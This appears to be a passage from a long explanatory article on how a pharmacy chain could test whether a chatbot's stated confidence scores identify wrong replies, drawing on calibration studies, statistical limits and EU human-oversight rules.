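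A difference in confidence between right and wrong answers can be statistically significant but too small to tell them apart reliably. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models exam questions from five medical specialties and had them divide 100% among the four options. Average confidence across the models was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, a statistically significant 64.4% against 59.0%. But its scores varied so much that the gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60, if the scores were roughly bell-shaped.

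Their results also show why comparing stated confidence between models is unreliable. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 76%. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and averaged 63%. A customer who asked both and trusted the more confident answer would usually pick the less accurate model.

Boie and colleagues measured only calibration. They gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average ECE, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Claude answered 88.6% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy that wrote "95" after every answer would also have an ECE of about 0.06, so we can't tell from Claude's ECE whether its confidence scores would help anyone find its mistakes.

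They also claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten would be confidently wrong. That doesn't follow, since a model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10.

Their breakdown by specialty is more useful. Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The pharmacy chain should likewise calculate its results separately for doses, interactions and side effects, because stated confidence can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one of these categories.

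With only 100 questions per specialty, however, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance if it was right 89% of the time and its scores fell evenly into three groups. The result for skin may therefore be mostly noise, but the result for preventive medicine is too high to be mostly noise.

### Why a low ECE is not enough

The three-part split of the Brier score, which explained Model B's advantage over Model A, also shows what ECE leaves out. To calculate it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group k, let w be its share of all the answers, f its average confidence and a its accuracy, and let A be the accuracy over all the answers. Then, apart from small differences within groups,

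Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first sum is the calibration error, which researchers confusingly call reliability although lower is better. The second is the resolution, which measures how well the signal sorts the answers. The last term is the same for every signal tested on the same answers.

Ghosh and colleagues calculated these parts for 842 test questions for which they had three signals from the small Qwen models: a stated confidence label, a probe and answer agreement.

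| Signal | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Answer agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.146 |

Stated confidence had about half the ECE of answer agreement, so a developer who looked only at ECE would choose stated confidence. But it also had half the resolution. Answer agreement gained 0.032 from its better resolution, five times the roughly 0.006 it lost from its worse calibration.

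The answers were right 28% of the time, so giving every answer a 28% chance of being right would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that Brier score by 15%, and answer agreement improved on it by 28%.

The low ECE of stated confidence is also weak evidence about the scores the models wrote, because Ghosh and colleagues first recalibrated those scores, adjusting them to match the accuracy observed on other questions. After recalibration, stated confidence never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, so a service that released only answers rated 90% or higher would have released nothing from those nine.

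Recalibration is worth doing because it takes little effort and can correct scores that are consistently too high. But it can't add resolution, since changing every 95 to an 80 doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Low AUROC or resolution is therefore a more serious failure than high ECE.

The number of groups also affects the ECE. Using ten groups instead of 15 lowered the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034, even though its scores were the same. The chain should choose its groups before it sees the results.

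### Rewordings and reruns

The chain should now rerun the test with exactly the same prompt, and then with two or three reworded requests for confidence. Scores also change by chance, and without the exact rerun the chain might attribute those changes to the wording.

Chance can affect a test of stated confidence a good deal. In the ultrasound study, Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 when Han and colleagues used the first reply, and 0.66 when they averaged it over all the replies that gave the most common answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64. They suspect that averaging had opposite effects on the two models because of chance variation in single replies.

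In the experiments on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, rewording moved the stated confidence of 4 to 9 answers in every 100 across a cutoff of 0.8. The chain should count these crossings at its own cutoff of 90 and check which replies crossed. Wrong replies that rise above 90 are more serious because they reach customers, while a right reply that drops below it only takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time.

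The chain should also reword some of the customers' questions. Omar and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each of their 655 questions twice, and two physicians who read a sample found that the meaning had not changed. The researchers pooled all three versions into a set of 1,965. The chain would learn more by comparing the versions, because a customer's phrasing shouldn't decide whether a pharmacist sees the reply.

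### Errors among high-confidence replies

In the radiology study by Shin and colleagues, language models gave a confidence of 8 or more out of 10 for 129 of their 146 seriously wrong answers (88.4%). The study used 200 reports from a Boston hospital, with ten questions about each. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, for a total of 12,000 answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer as accurate, incomplete or seriously wrong.

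But nearly all the answers had a confidence of 8 or more. The error rates in the paper imply a share of about 97% for Claude and over 99% for the other two. If the models had assigned scores at random, about 99% of the worst errors would have come with high confidence. The reported figure of 88.4% is lower, so a low score may have been a rare but real warning. Even this is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the number of worst errors as 131, and if that is correct, almost none of them had low scores.

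The pharmacy chain instead needs the share of high-confidence replies that are wrong. In the radiology study, Gemini marked 16.1% of GPT-4o mini's high-confidence answers as less than accurate, 5.9% of Claude's and 5.0% of Grok's. For all answers, the shares were 16.1%, 6.2% and 5.1%, so selecting the high-confidence ones made almost no difference.

Suppose the chain does better than this, and pharmacists find no errors in 60 replies rated 90% or higher. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 60 correct replies in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chain can therefore rule out an error rate above about 5%, but not 4%. With 1,000 such replies a day, a 4% error rate would mean that 40 customers a day could get wrong advice.

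The general version is called the rule of three. If there are no errors in n replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Finding one or two errors doesn't ruin a test, but it raises the number of replies needed:

| To show that the error rate is below | With no errors | With 1 error | With 2 errors |
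|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 replies | 95 | 126 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

The chain should fix the number of replies before it starts, because these limits don't hold if it keeps adding replies until the result looks good. The limits also assume that each reply is a separate case. Sixty replies to 20 questions, each asked three times, may give little more information than 20 replies, which would put the limit near 15%. The 1,965 questions in the study by Omar and colleagues and the 123 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol include such repeats.

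The number of wrong replies usually limits how precisely the test can measure discrimination. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and whose scores have an AUROC of 0.70, a standard approximation puts the margin of error at about ±0.15 with 10 wrong replies, ±0.07 with 50 and ±0.05 with 100. Fifty wrong replies is a reasonable minimum, and the pharmacists would have to mark about 500 replies to find them.

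### A baseline that sees only the type of question

As in the example of common and rare drugs, scores can look informative just because they vary with the type of question. *ConfidenceBench* is an extreme case. Its 200 questions are split evenly among four types, and one volunteer with internet access had a minute to answer each question. The volunteer correctly answered 92% of the spatial puzzles, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the questions that required looking up a particular word in a book, and 28% of the nearly unknowable questions, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

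Someone who knew only these four percentages, and used them as the confidence for every question of each type, would get an AUROC of about 0.81 without reading any answers. (The figure is approximate because the four percentages average 66%, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues put the volunteer's overall accuracy at 70.5%.) A chatbot's stated confidence could therefore score 0.81 on such a set without containing any information about its individual replies.

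They compare their models with an easier baseline, a random guess at 25% confidence, which has a Brier score of 0.1875. Even Model A, which stated 80% every time, does better, scoring 0.16.

To build a better baseline, the chain can have someone sort the questions by type without seeing the replies. It then splits the questions in half at random, measures the chatbot's accuracy for each type in one half, and uses those accuracies as confidence scores for the other half. The chatbot's stated confidence passes if its AUROC on the second half is clearly higher than the baseline's. It should also separate right replies from wrong ones within each type, because a pharmacist choosing between two questions about interactions needs that distinction. None of the four medical studies makes this comparison.

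Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether ten replies to a question would disagree, and compared them with a stricter baseline, a simple classifier that was given only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset that tested factual recall, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest point in the model where the probe worked. Probes deeper in the models did better than the classifier.

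Recalibrating scores separately for each type of question can make them look better than they are. In the Qwen models, raw stated confidence and probe scores had a correlation of only 0.086. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each combination of model and dataset separately, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83, mostly because both signals now tracked how hard each combination was. Some of the resolution in their Brier scores may also come from these differences in difficulty. The chain should therefore check results within each question type as well as the pooled results.

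### Checking the labels

All these figures depend on correct marking, and the radiology study shows how much automatic marking can distort them. Three radiologists rated 1,200 of the answers without seeing Gemini's marks. They and a senior colleague then settled the disagreements, this time with access to Gemini's reasons. The final expert marks agreed with Gemini's 90.5% of the time.

Marking every answer as accurate would also have produced high agreement with the experts, 97.2%, because they considered 1,166 of the 1,200 answers accurate. Of the 17 answers in the sample that Gemini had marked as seriously wrong, the experts agreed on three and considered 11 accurate. They also found two serious errors in answers that Gemini had marked as accurate.

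If the rest of the 12,000 answers were similar, most of the errors behind the 88.4% were not serious. The experts may also have been too generous to Gemini, since they had read its reasons. This doesn't make the models' confidence scores more useful, but it means nobody knows how many serious errors came with high confidence.

Other marking methods make different errors. When Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic marks by hand, 195 were correct. In the other five cases, the program had rejected right answers to math problems because of their formatting. Sánchez found that two of the 41 questions about financial documents were faulty, and that several of the paper's conclusions depended on the marking method. GPT-5.6 Sol would still be overconfident without those two questions. Even if all six of its answers to them were among its 21 errors, it would have been right on 87% of the rest.

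In the pharmacy, a second pharmacist should recheck every high-confidence reply marked wrong, and at least a random sample of those marked right, without seeing the first mark or the chatbot's score. Rechecking the replies marked right matters more for safety. If one of the 60 replies marked right turns out to be wrong, the highest plausible error rate rises from about 5% to about 8%.

### After an update

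Every model in the four medical studies now has a successor, including the more recent ones, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Omar and colleagues tested models that are several generations old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The studies still show how to test a model and what can go wrong, but their numbers don't apply to the model a pharmacy would use today.

Newer models are not reliably better. In *ConfidenceBench*, which covers 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, so its size may matter more than its age, but a company that switched to it to save money would still have had worse scores.

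The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are even more recent, and they show that a leading model in 2026 could still give nearly every answer a score close to 100. They come from one small test on finance questions by an author at a company, so they don't show how the model would rate its answers about drugs. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released newer models by the time the paper appeared.

The chain therefore has to repeat its test whenever the model version, system prompt, settings or drug database changes. It can save some work by reusing the old questions and having pharmacists mark only the replies whose advice has changed. The new confidence scores still need a full analysis, because they can change even when the advice doesn't.

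It should keep its questions private, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues do, because a later model may have been trained on anything published. Adding a fresh sample of customers' questions each time also guards against this and shows whether customers have started asking about something new.

### What each result permits

The chain should decide before the test what it will do with each possible result. Otherwise it may be tempted to find a use for whatever scores it gets.

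| Result of the test | Permitted use of stated confidence | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all scores are the same, or AUROC is no better than chance | None | Showing the score to customers or sorting replies by it |
| AUROC is above chance but no better than the question-type baseline | None for individual replies; sort by question type instead | Treating a high score as evidence that a particular reply is right |
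| Scores beat the baseline but are poorly calibrated | Choosing which replies pharmacists read first | Quoting the score as a percentage |
| Scores are well calibrated but have low resolution | Estimating how many errors a large batch contains | Using the score to find those errors |
| Scores beat the baseline, but rewording moves many replies across the cutoff | Ordering the replies for review, with the tested prompt only | Releasing replies because they are above a fixed cutoff |
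| Scores pass every step, and the highest plausible error rate among high-confidence replies is below a limit set in advance | Lighter checks on high-confidence replies where an error would do little harm, with regular spot checks | Dropping checks where a single error could do serious harm |
| Experts overturn many labels | None until the replies have been marked again | Reporting any of the figures above |
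| The model, prompt, database or kind of question has changed | None until the chain repeats the test | Carrying over the old cutoff |

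## Making decisions that do not rest on stated confidence

Even if stated confidence fails the test or has not been tested yet, the pharmacy chain has to decide which replies its pharmacists read. It can still add a check when stated confidence is low, but it can remove a check for high stated confidence only after testing high-confidence replies to the same kind of question and finding few enough errors.

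Under this asymmetric rule, the kind of question determines how replies are normally handled, and stated confidence can only make that handling more cautious. If pharmacists normally read every reply about doses, they do so whether the chatbot's stated confidence is 70% or 99%. Replies about storing medicines may normally go straight to customers, but a stated confidence of 50% is reason enough to hold one back.

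### The case for the rule

A needless check takes a pharmacist a few minutes, but skipping a check may leave a customer taking the wrong dose. Models also tend to give confidence scores that are too high, so wrong answers often come with high scores.

The asymmetric rule also limits the damage when the scores change. Suppose an update makes the chatbot write "99%" after every reply. A chain that skipped checks above 90% would stop checking, possibly without noticing. A chain that followed the asymmetric rule would lose only the extra checks that low scores used to trigger, and pharmacists would still read every reply about doses.

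The test has to use the same kind of question because good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had language models decide which of two replies was better and state their confidence. One judge with 8 billion parameters had an expected calibration error of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. RewardBench was easier, so a judge that was nearly always very confident was also nearly always right. A chain that tested its chatbot on easy questions could drop the checks on hard ones and only then find that the confidence scores were unreliable there.

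*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a stricter version of the rule for a program that suggests diagnoses from clinical notes. The system sends a case to a person if any of three conditions holds: the program's confidence is below a cutoff, the symptoms don't clearly support the diagnosis, or the language of the notes makes an error more likely. High confidence alone therefore never exempts a case from review. Based on their tests of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, Meyer and colleagues similarly recommend using confidence as a trigger for outside verification.

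### What a check is worth

Suppose a wrong reply does $500 of harm on average, counting the many harmless errors along with the few serious ones, and a pharmacist's check costs $10. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when

measured error rate × harm > cost of checking.

With these figures, the chain should check any group of replies in which more than 2% are wrong.

If a wrong reply would cause $500 of harm, and a check costs more than $5 but less than $15, the decision to check depends on which error rate is used. If pharmacists have found that 3% of replies with a stated confidence of 99% are wrong, checking one prevents $15 of harm on average and is worth its cost. A reader who relied on the stated confidence would expect only $5 of harm and skip the check. The difference between 99% and 97% changes the decision, though it would mean little to most readers.

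Low confidence scores are useful when checking every reply would cost more than it saved. Suppose only 1% of replies about storing medicines are wrong, too few to justify checking them all. If 6% of the replies with low scores are wrong, checking those prevents $30 of harm per reply on average, three times the cost of a check.

The totals for 1,000 replies of each kind show how important testing is. In the first group, the chatbot gives low scores to 100 replies, six of which are wrong. In the second, it gives high scores to 800 replies, and 30 of the 1,000 replies are wrong.

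| Replies | What pharmacists check | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrong | Nothing | $0 | 10 | $5,000 |
| 1% wrong | Everything | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 1% wrong | Only the 100 low scores | $1,000 | 4 | $3,000 |
| 3% wrong | Nothing | $0 | 30 | $15,000 |
| 3% wrong | Everything | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 3% wrong | All but the high scores, if 0.5% of those are wrong | $2,000 | 4 | $4,000 |
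| 3% wrong | All but the high scores, if 3% of those are wrong | $2,000 | 24 | $14,000 |

In the last two rows, the chain skips the same 800 checks, but compared with checking everything, it saves $6,000 in one case and loses $4,000 in the other. The chatbot could write "99%" on all 800 replies in both cases, so the chain can't tell which case it is in until pharmacists have marked some of the replies.

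Even a tiny chance of error justifies a call, both for the tenant with the eviction notice and for the woman who might need an ambulance. No percentage from a chatbot could show the tenant that the chance of a wrong deadline is small enough to ignore.

### Checks that miss errors

The formula assumes that a check always catches the error, but no real check does. If pharmacists catch only a share k of the errors, the benefit shrinks to k times the error rate times the harm. For the replies with a 3% error rate, a check is worth $10 only if pharmacists catch at least two-thirds of the errors. For the flagged replies with a 6% error rate, catching one-third is enough.

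A check can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose pharmacists catch 80% of errors but wrongly "correct" 1% of right replies, and that both kinds of error do the same harm. With 3% of replies wrong, a check prevents an average of $12 of harm and causes $4.85, so the net benefit of about $7 no longer covers the cost of the check. The chain should therefore measure how well its pharmacists check, for instance by adding replies with known errors to their queue. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI systems in companies, likewise treats human review as part of the system under test instead of assuming that a case is safe once a person has seen it.

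### Reviewers' time

The asymmetric rule can waste reviewers' time, since low scores add checks at once while high scores remove them only after a test. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an extreme example, a program that looks for surface defects in images of industrial products. The program sent every image with a score below 0.90 to a person, 237 of 270 in all, and only two of those 237 classifications were wrong. Someone who reads 235 right answers to find two wrong ones may also stop reading carefully.

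Most of that waste came from the cutoff, though. Both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, and the program was right about all 223 images between 0.60 and 0.90. At the pharmacy's prices, checking all 237 would prevent about $4 of harm per check and lose money, while checking only the lowest 14 would prevent about $71 per check. Two errors are too few to justify choosing 0.60 as the new cutoff, and the scores came from an image classifier, not from stated confidence. Still, a low score should keep triggering checks only if the replies it flags are wrong often enough to justify the cost.

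Having pharmacists check every reply about doses also shows how often the high-confidence ones are wrong, which is the evidence needed to relax the rule. With a break-even error rate of 2%, about 150 high-confidence replies without an error would be enough to drop the routine check on them, provided the chain fixed that number in advance and the pharmacists didn't see the scores. The chain should still check a random few afterwards, because otherwise it would have no way to notice a rise in the error rate.

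Sometimes there are more worthwhile checks than hours to make them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

risk of error × chance that a reviewer can fix it × harm ÷ cost of the check.

This is the same comparison as before, written as a ratio. The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors. With a limit of 144 answers to review, almost all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the full formula. But ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that someone could fix from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the full formula.

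Despite the gain, the new queue contained nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, but none of the answers that stretched a finding beyond the cases it applied to. When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, their method left more harm unreviewed than ranking by risk did. They also simulated the repairs without human reviewers, and counted an answer as safe only if the data supplied a correction. A pharmacist who can't correct a reply can still stop it from reaching the customer. For advice, the second term should therefore be the chance that a reviewer prevents the harm, even without supplying the right answer.

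### Other evidence about an answer

The chain can use five kinds of evidence other than the chatbot's own rating to decide which replies to check. The resources needed to gather this evidence vary widely by kind.

| Evidence | How it works | Extra cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | A program reads the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer | Almost nothing, if the vendor provides it | It can be near 100% for a wrong answer, and low for a right one with many possible wordings |
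| Answer agreement or semantic entropy | The same model answers several times, and a program compares the answers | Ten to 20 times the computing | The model repeats the same mistake |
| A second model | Another model answers the question or checks the reply | At least one more call | Both models make the same mistake, or only the second is wrong |
| Retrieved sources | The system finds a document and compares the reply with it | A search, and someone to keep the documents current | The document is outdated, or concerns a different drug or patient |
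| A qualified person | A pharmacist or lawyer reads the reply | Several minutes of paid time | The person misses the error or defers to the model |

Token probability takes little compute to obtain, but how well it works depends on the model and the kind of answer. Radharapu and colleagues note that some correction methods work only for single-token answers, so they don't suit models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Matta and colleagues tested the variant that uses the probability a model assigns to "true" when judging its own answer. On difficult factual questions, its AUROC was 0.60, only slightly above that of stated confidence and far below that of answer agreement.

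A model's answers to the same question can vary because it picks its words partly at random. Treating that variation as doubt assumes that the model varies its answers exactly as much as it is uncertain. Matta and colleagues point out that researchers usually leave this assumption unstated. When Matta and colleagues reworded questions, agreement among the answers changed by 16 percentage points on average, although the right answers stayed the same.

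Checking whether replies agree is therefore most useful as a warning. If ten replies give three different deadlines, at least some must be wrong, and the tenant knows he has to check. If all ten give 30 days, they could still all be wrong, just as DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 repeated some of their errors in every sample. The asymmetric rule therefore suits agreement as well as stated confidence.

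A second model may not share the first one's mistakes, but it makes its own. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that, on 1,218 prompts about published articles, the small model was right 92.7% of the time and the much larger Gemma 4 31B was right 87.5% of the time. Gemma was right on 37 of the 89 prompts the small model got wrong, but the two accuracies imply that it was wrong on 100 prompts the small model got right.

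Gemma would thus be a bad replacement for the small model, but comparing their answers would help find errors. The two disagreed on at least those 137 prompts, and the small model was wrong on at least 27% of the prompts where they disagreed, compared with 7% overall. A person who checked only the disagreements could still miss up to 52 errors where both models gave the same wrong answer. Handing the small model's least confident answers to Gemma worked less well. With another version of the small model, handing over 10% of the answers lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

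A second model used as a checker can also raise many false alarms. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 compare 100 of DeepSeek Flash's biographical claims with Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers checked those 20 themselves and found that 15 were not. They didn't recheck the claims that Sonnet 5 had accepted, so nobody knows how many errors it missed.

Retrieved sources are the only evidence in the table that a customer can inspect without an expert. A drug leaflet shows whether the limit in the reply is right. It helps less when a reply applies a correct statement to the wrong people, such as an adult dose to a child, because the number still matches. The orthopedic system sensibly sends a case to a person when the notes are insufficient to support the diagnosis, as well as when they contradict it. The pharmacy should likewise send a question to a person when its search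 finds no relevant leaflet, since a chatbot may still answer fluently from memory.

A qualified person is usually the best check and the most expensive, but the system can mislead the person checking it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Perhaps they took the abstention as a sign that there was little to find. If so, a bare "low confidence" flag could make a pharmacist's check worse. A flag that names the claim to check, such as the maximum dose for a child of this weight, gives the pharmacist a specific task and is less likely to be misread in that way.

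### Caution and skill in a hospital study

A system can make fewer dangerous errors just by being more cautious, without being any better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. The study followed patients who had survived a burst blood vessel near the brain. Some of these patients later lose blood flow to part of the brain, usually between three days and two weeks after the bleed, and this can cause a stroke.

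The researchers gave the records of 216 patients from a Turkish hospital to GPT-5.5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, and to two intensive care specialists. Each rated every patient's risk as low, moderate or high three times, first with data from day 1, then with day 3 added, and then with day 5. A separate panel determined that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, and left out 15 unclear cases.

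Ay and colleagues call it false reassurance when someone rates a patient's risk as low and the patient then develops the complication. (This is a different use of the term from the earlier one, where readers took a missing hedge as a sign that an answer was right.) The model had the fewest such cases at every stage:

| Data available | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
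| Day 1 | 7 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

But the model wasn't better than the specialists at telling which patients were in danger. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.75, and theirs from 0.71 to 0.76. It gave less false reassurance because it seldom rated anyone as low risk, and a rater who never did so would give none. Among patients who never developed the complication, the model rated only 30.5% as low risk, while the specialists rated about 53% that way.

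Averaged over the three stages, the model falsely reassured 4 of the 60 patients who developed the complication, and the specialists falsely reassured about 10. Of the 141 who did not develop it, the model rated about 98 as moderate or high risk, and the specialists about 66. The model's caution therefore meant about 6 fewer false reassurances but about 32 more false alarms. That is a good trade if missing a complication is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

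Catching more complications may well be worth more false alarms, since 45% of the patients with the complication died in intensive care, compared with 15% of the others. But a false alarm can mean scans and days of close monitoring. The specialists could also have made much the same trade by rating fewer patients as low risk, so a hospital that wants more caution can change its threshold without buying a model.

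The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its predictions were right. It averaged 74% for right predictions and 73% for wrong ones, and about a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of at least 75% were wrong. By comparison, predicting that no patient would develop the complication would have been wrong for 30% of patients. When the researchers repeated some of the questions, the model's estimates of patient risk barely changed, but its stated confidence was only moderately consistent. The risk estimates were more useful than the stated confidence.

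These results come from one hospital and include only patients who were still under its care on day 5. In 16 of the 60, doctors had already documented the complication by then, so the last set of records may have contained early signs of it. The specialists also chose among four probability ranges while the model gave exact percentages, and the comparison partly depends on this difference. When the researchers sorted the model's figures into the same four ranges, they could no longer show that, with only the first day's data, it was about as good as the specialists.

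### What to show the user

Ay and colleagues warn that showing clinicians the model's confidence could encourage unwarranted trust, and say that researchers still need to test whether to display it, hide it or explain it. Until someone has done so for a given product, the safer choice is to keep the percentage off the customer's screen and show what the system did because of it. For example, instead of "62% confident", which leaves the customer to decide alone what to do, the screen could say "A pharmacist will confirm this dose within 15 minutes, so please wait before taking it."

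Unchecked replies should name the fact that would change the answer and say where to confirm it. The chain should avoid green ticks and labels such as "high confidence", because customers may take them to mean that someone has checked the reply. It could show "checked by a pharmacist", but only when that is true.

If a customer asks the chatbot how sure it is, refusing to answer would seem evasive. The chatbot could say, "I can't give you a reliable percentage. The part most worth checking is the daily limit, which is on the back of the packet." This keeps the caution and lets the customer check the limit without relying on the model.

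The display for pharmacists should show why the system flagged a reply and which source it used, but show the chatbot's confidence score only after they have made their own judgment, if at all. Otherwise, a busy pharmacist who sees "98%" may approve a reply she would have questioned.

### The European rules on human oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses this tendency. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

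These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

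A chatbot that gives general information about medicines may not count as high-risk, so the pharmacy chain would need legal advice on whether Article 14 covers its system. Article 14 also doesn't specify whether providers should show a confidence score or how to test one.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *OmniMed-Jev* cites 2026 research in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate even after training in AI literacy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a pharmacist's employer decides how many replies she has to read in an hour, and a warning about over-reliance won't help her much if she has 20 seconds for each.

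For one use, remote identification from biometric data such as a person's face, Article 14 does require a check that doesn't depend on the system's confidence. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.
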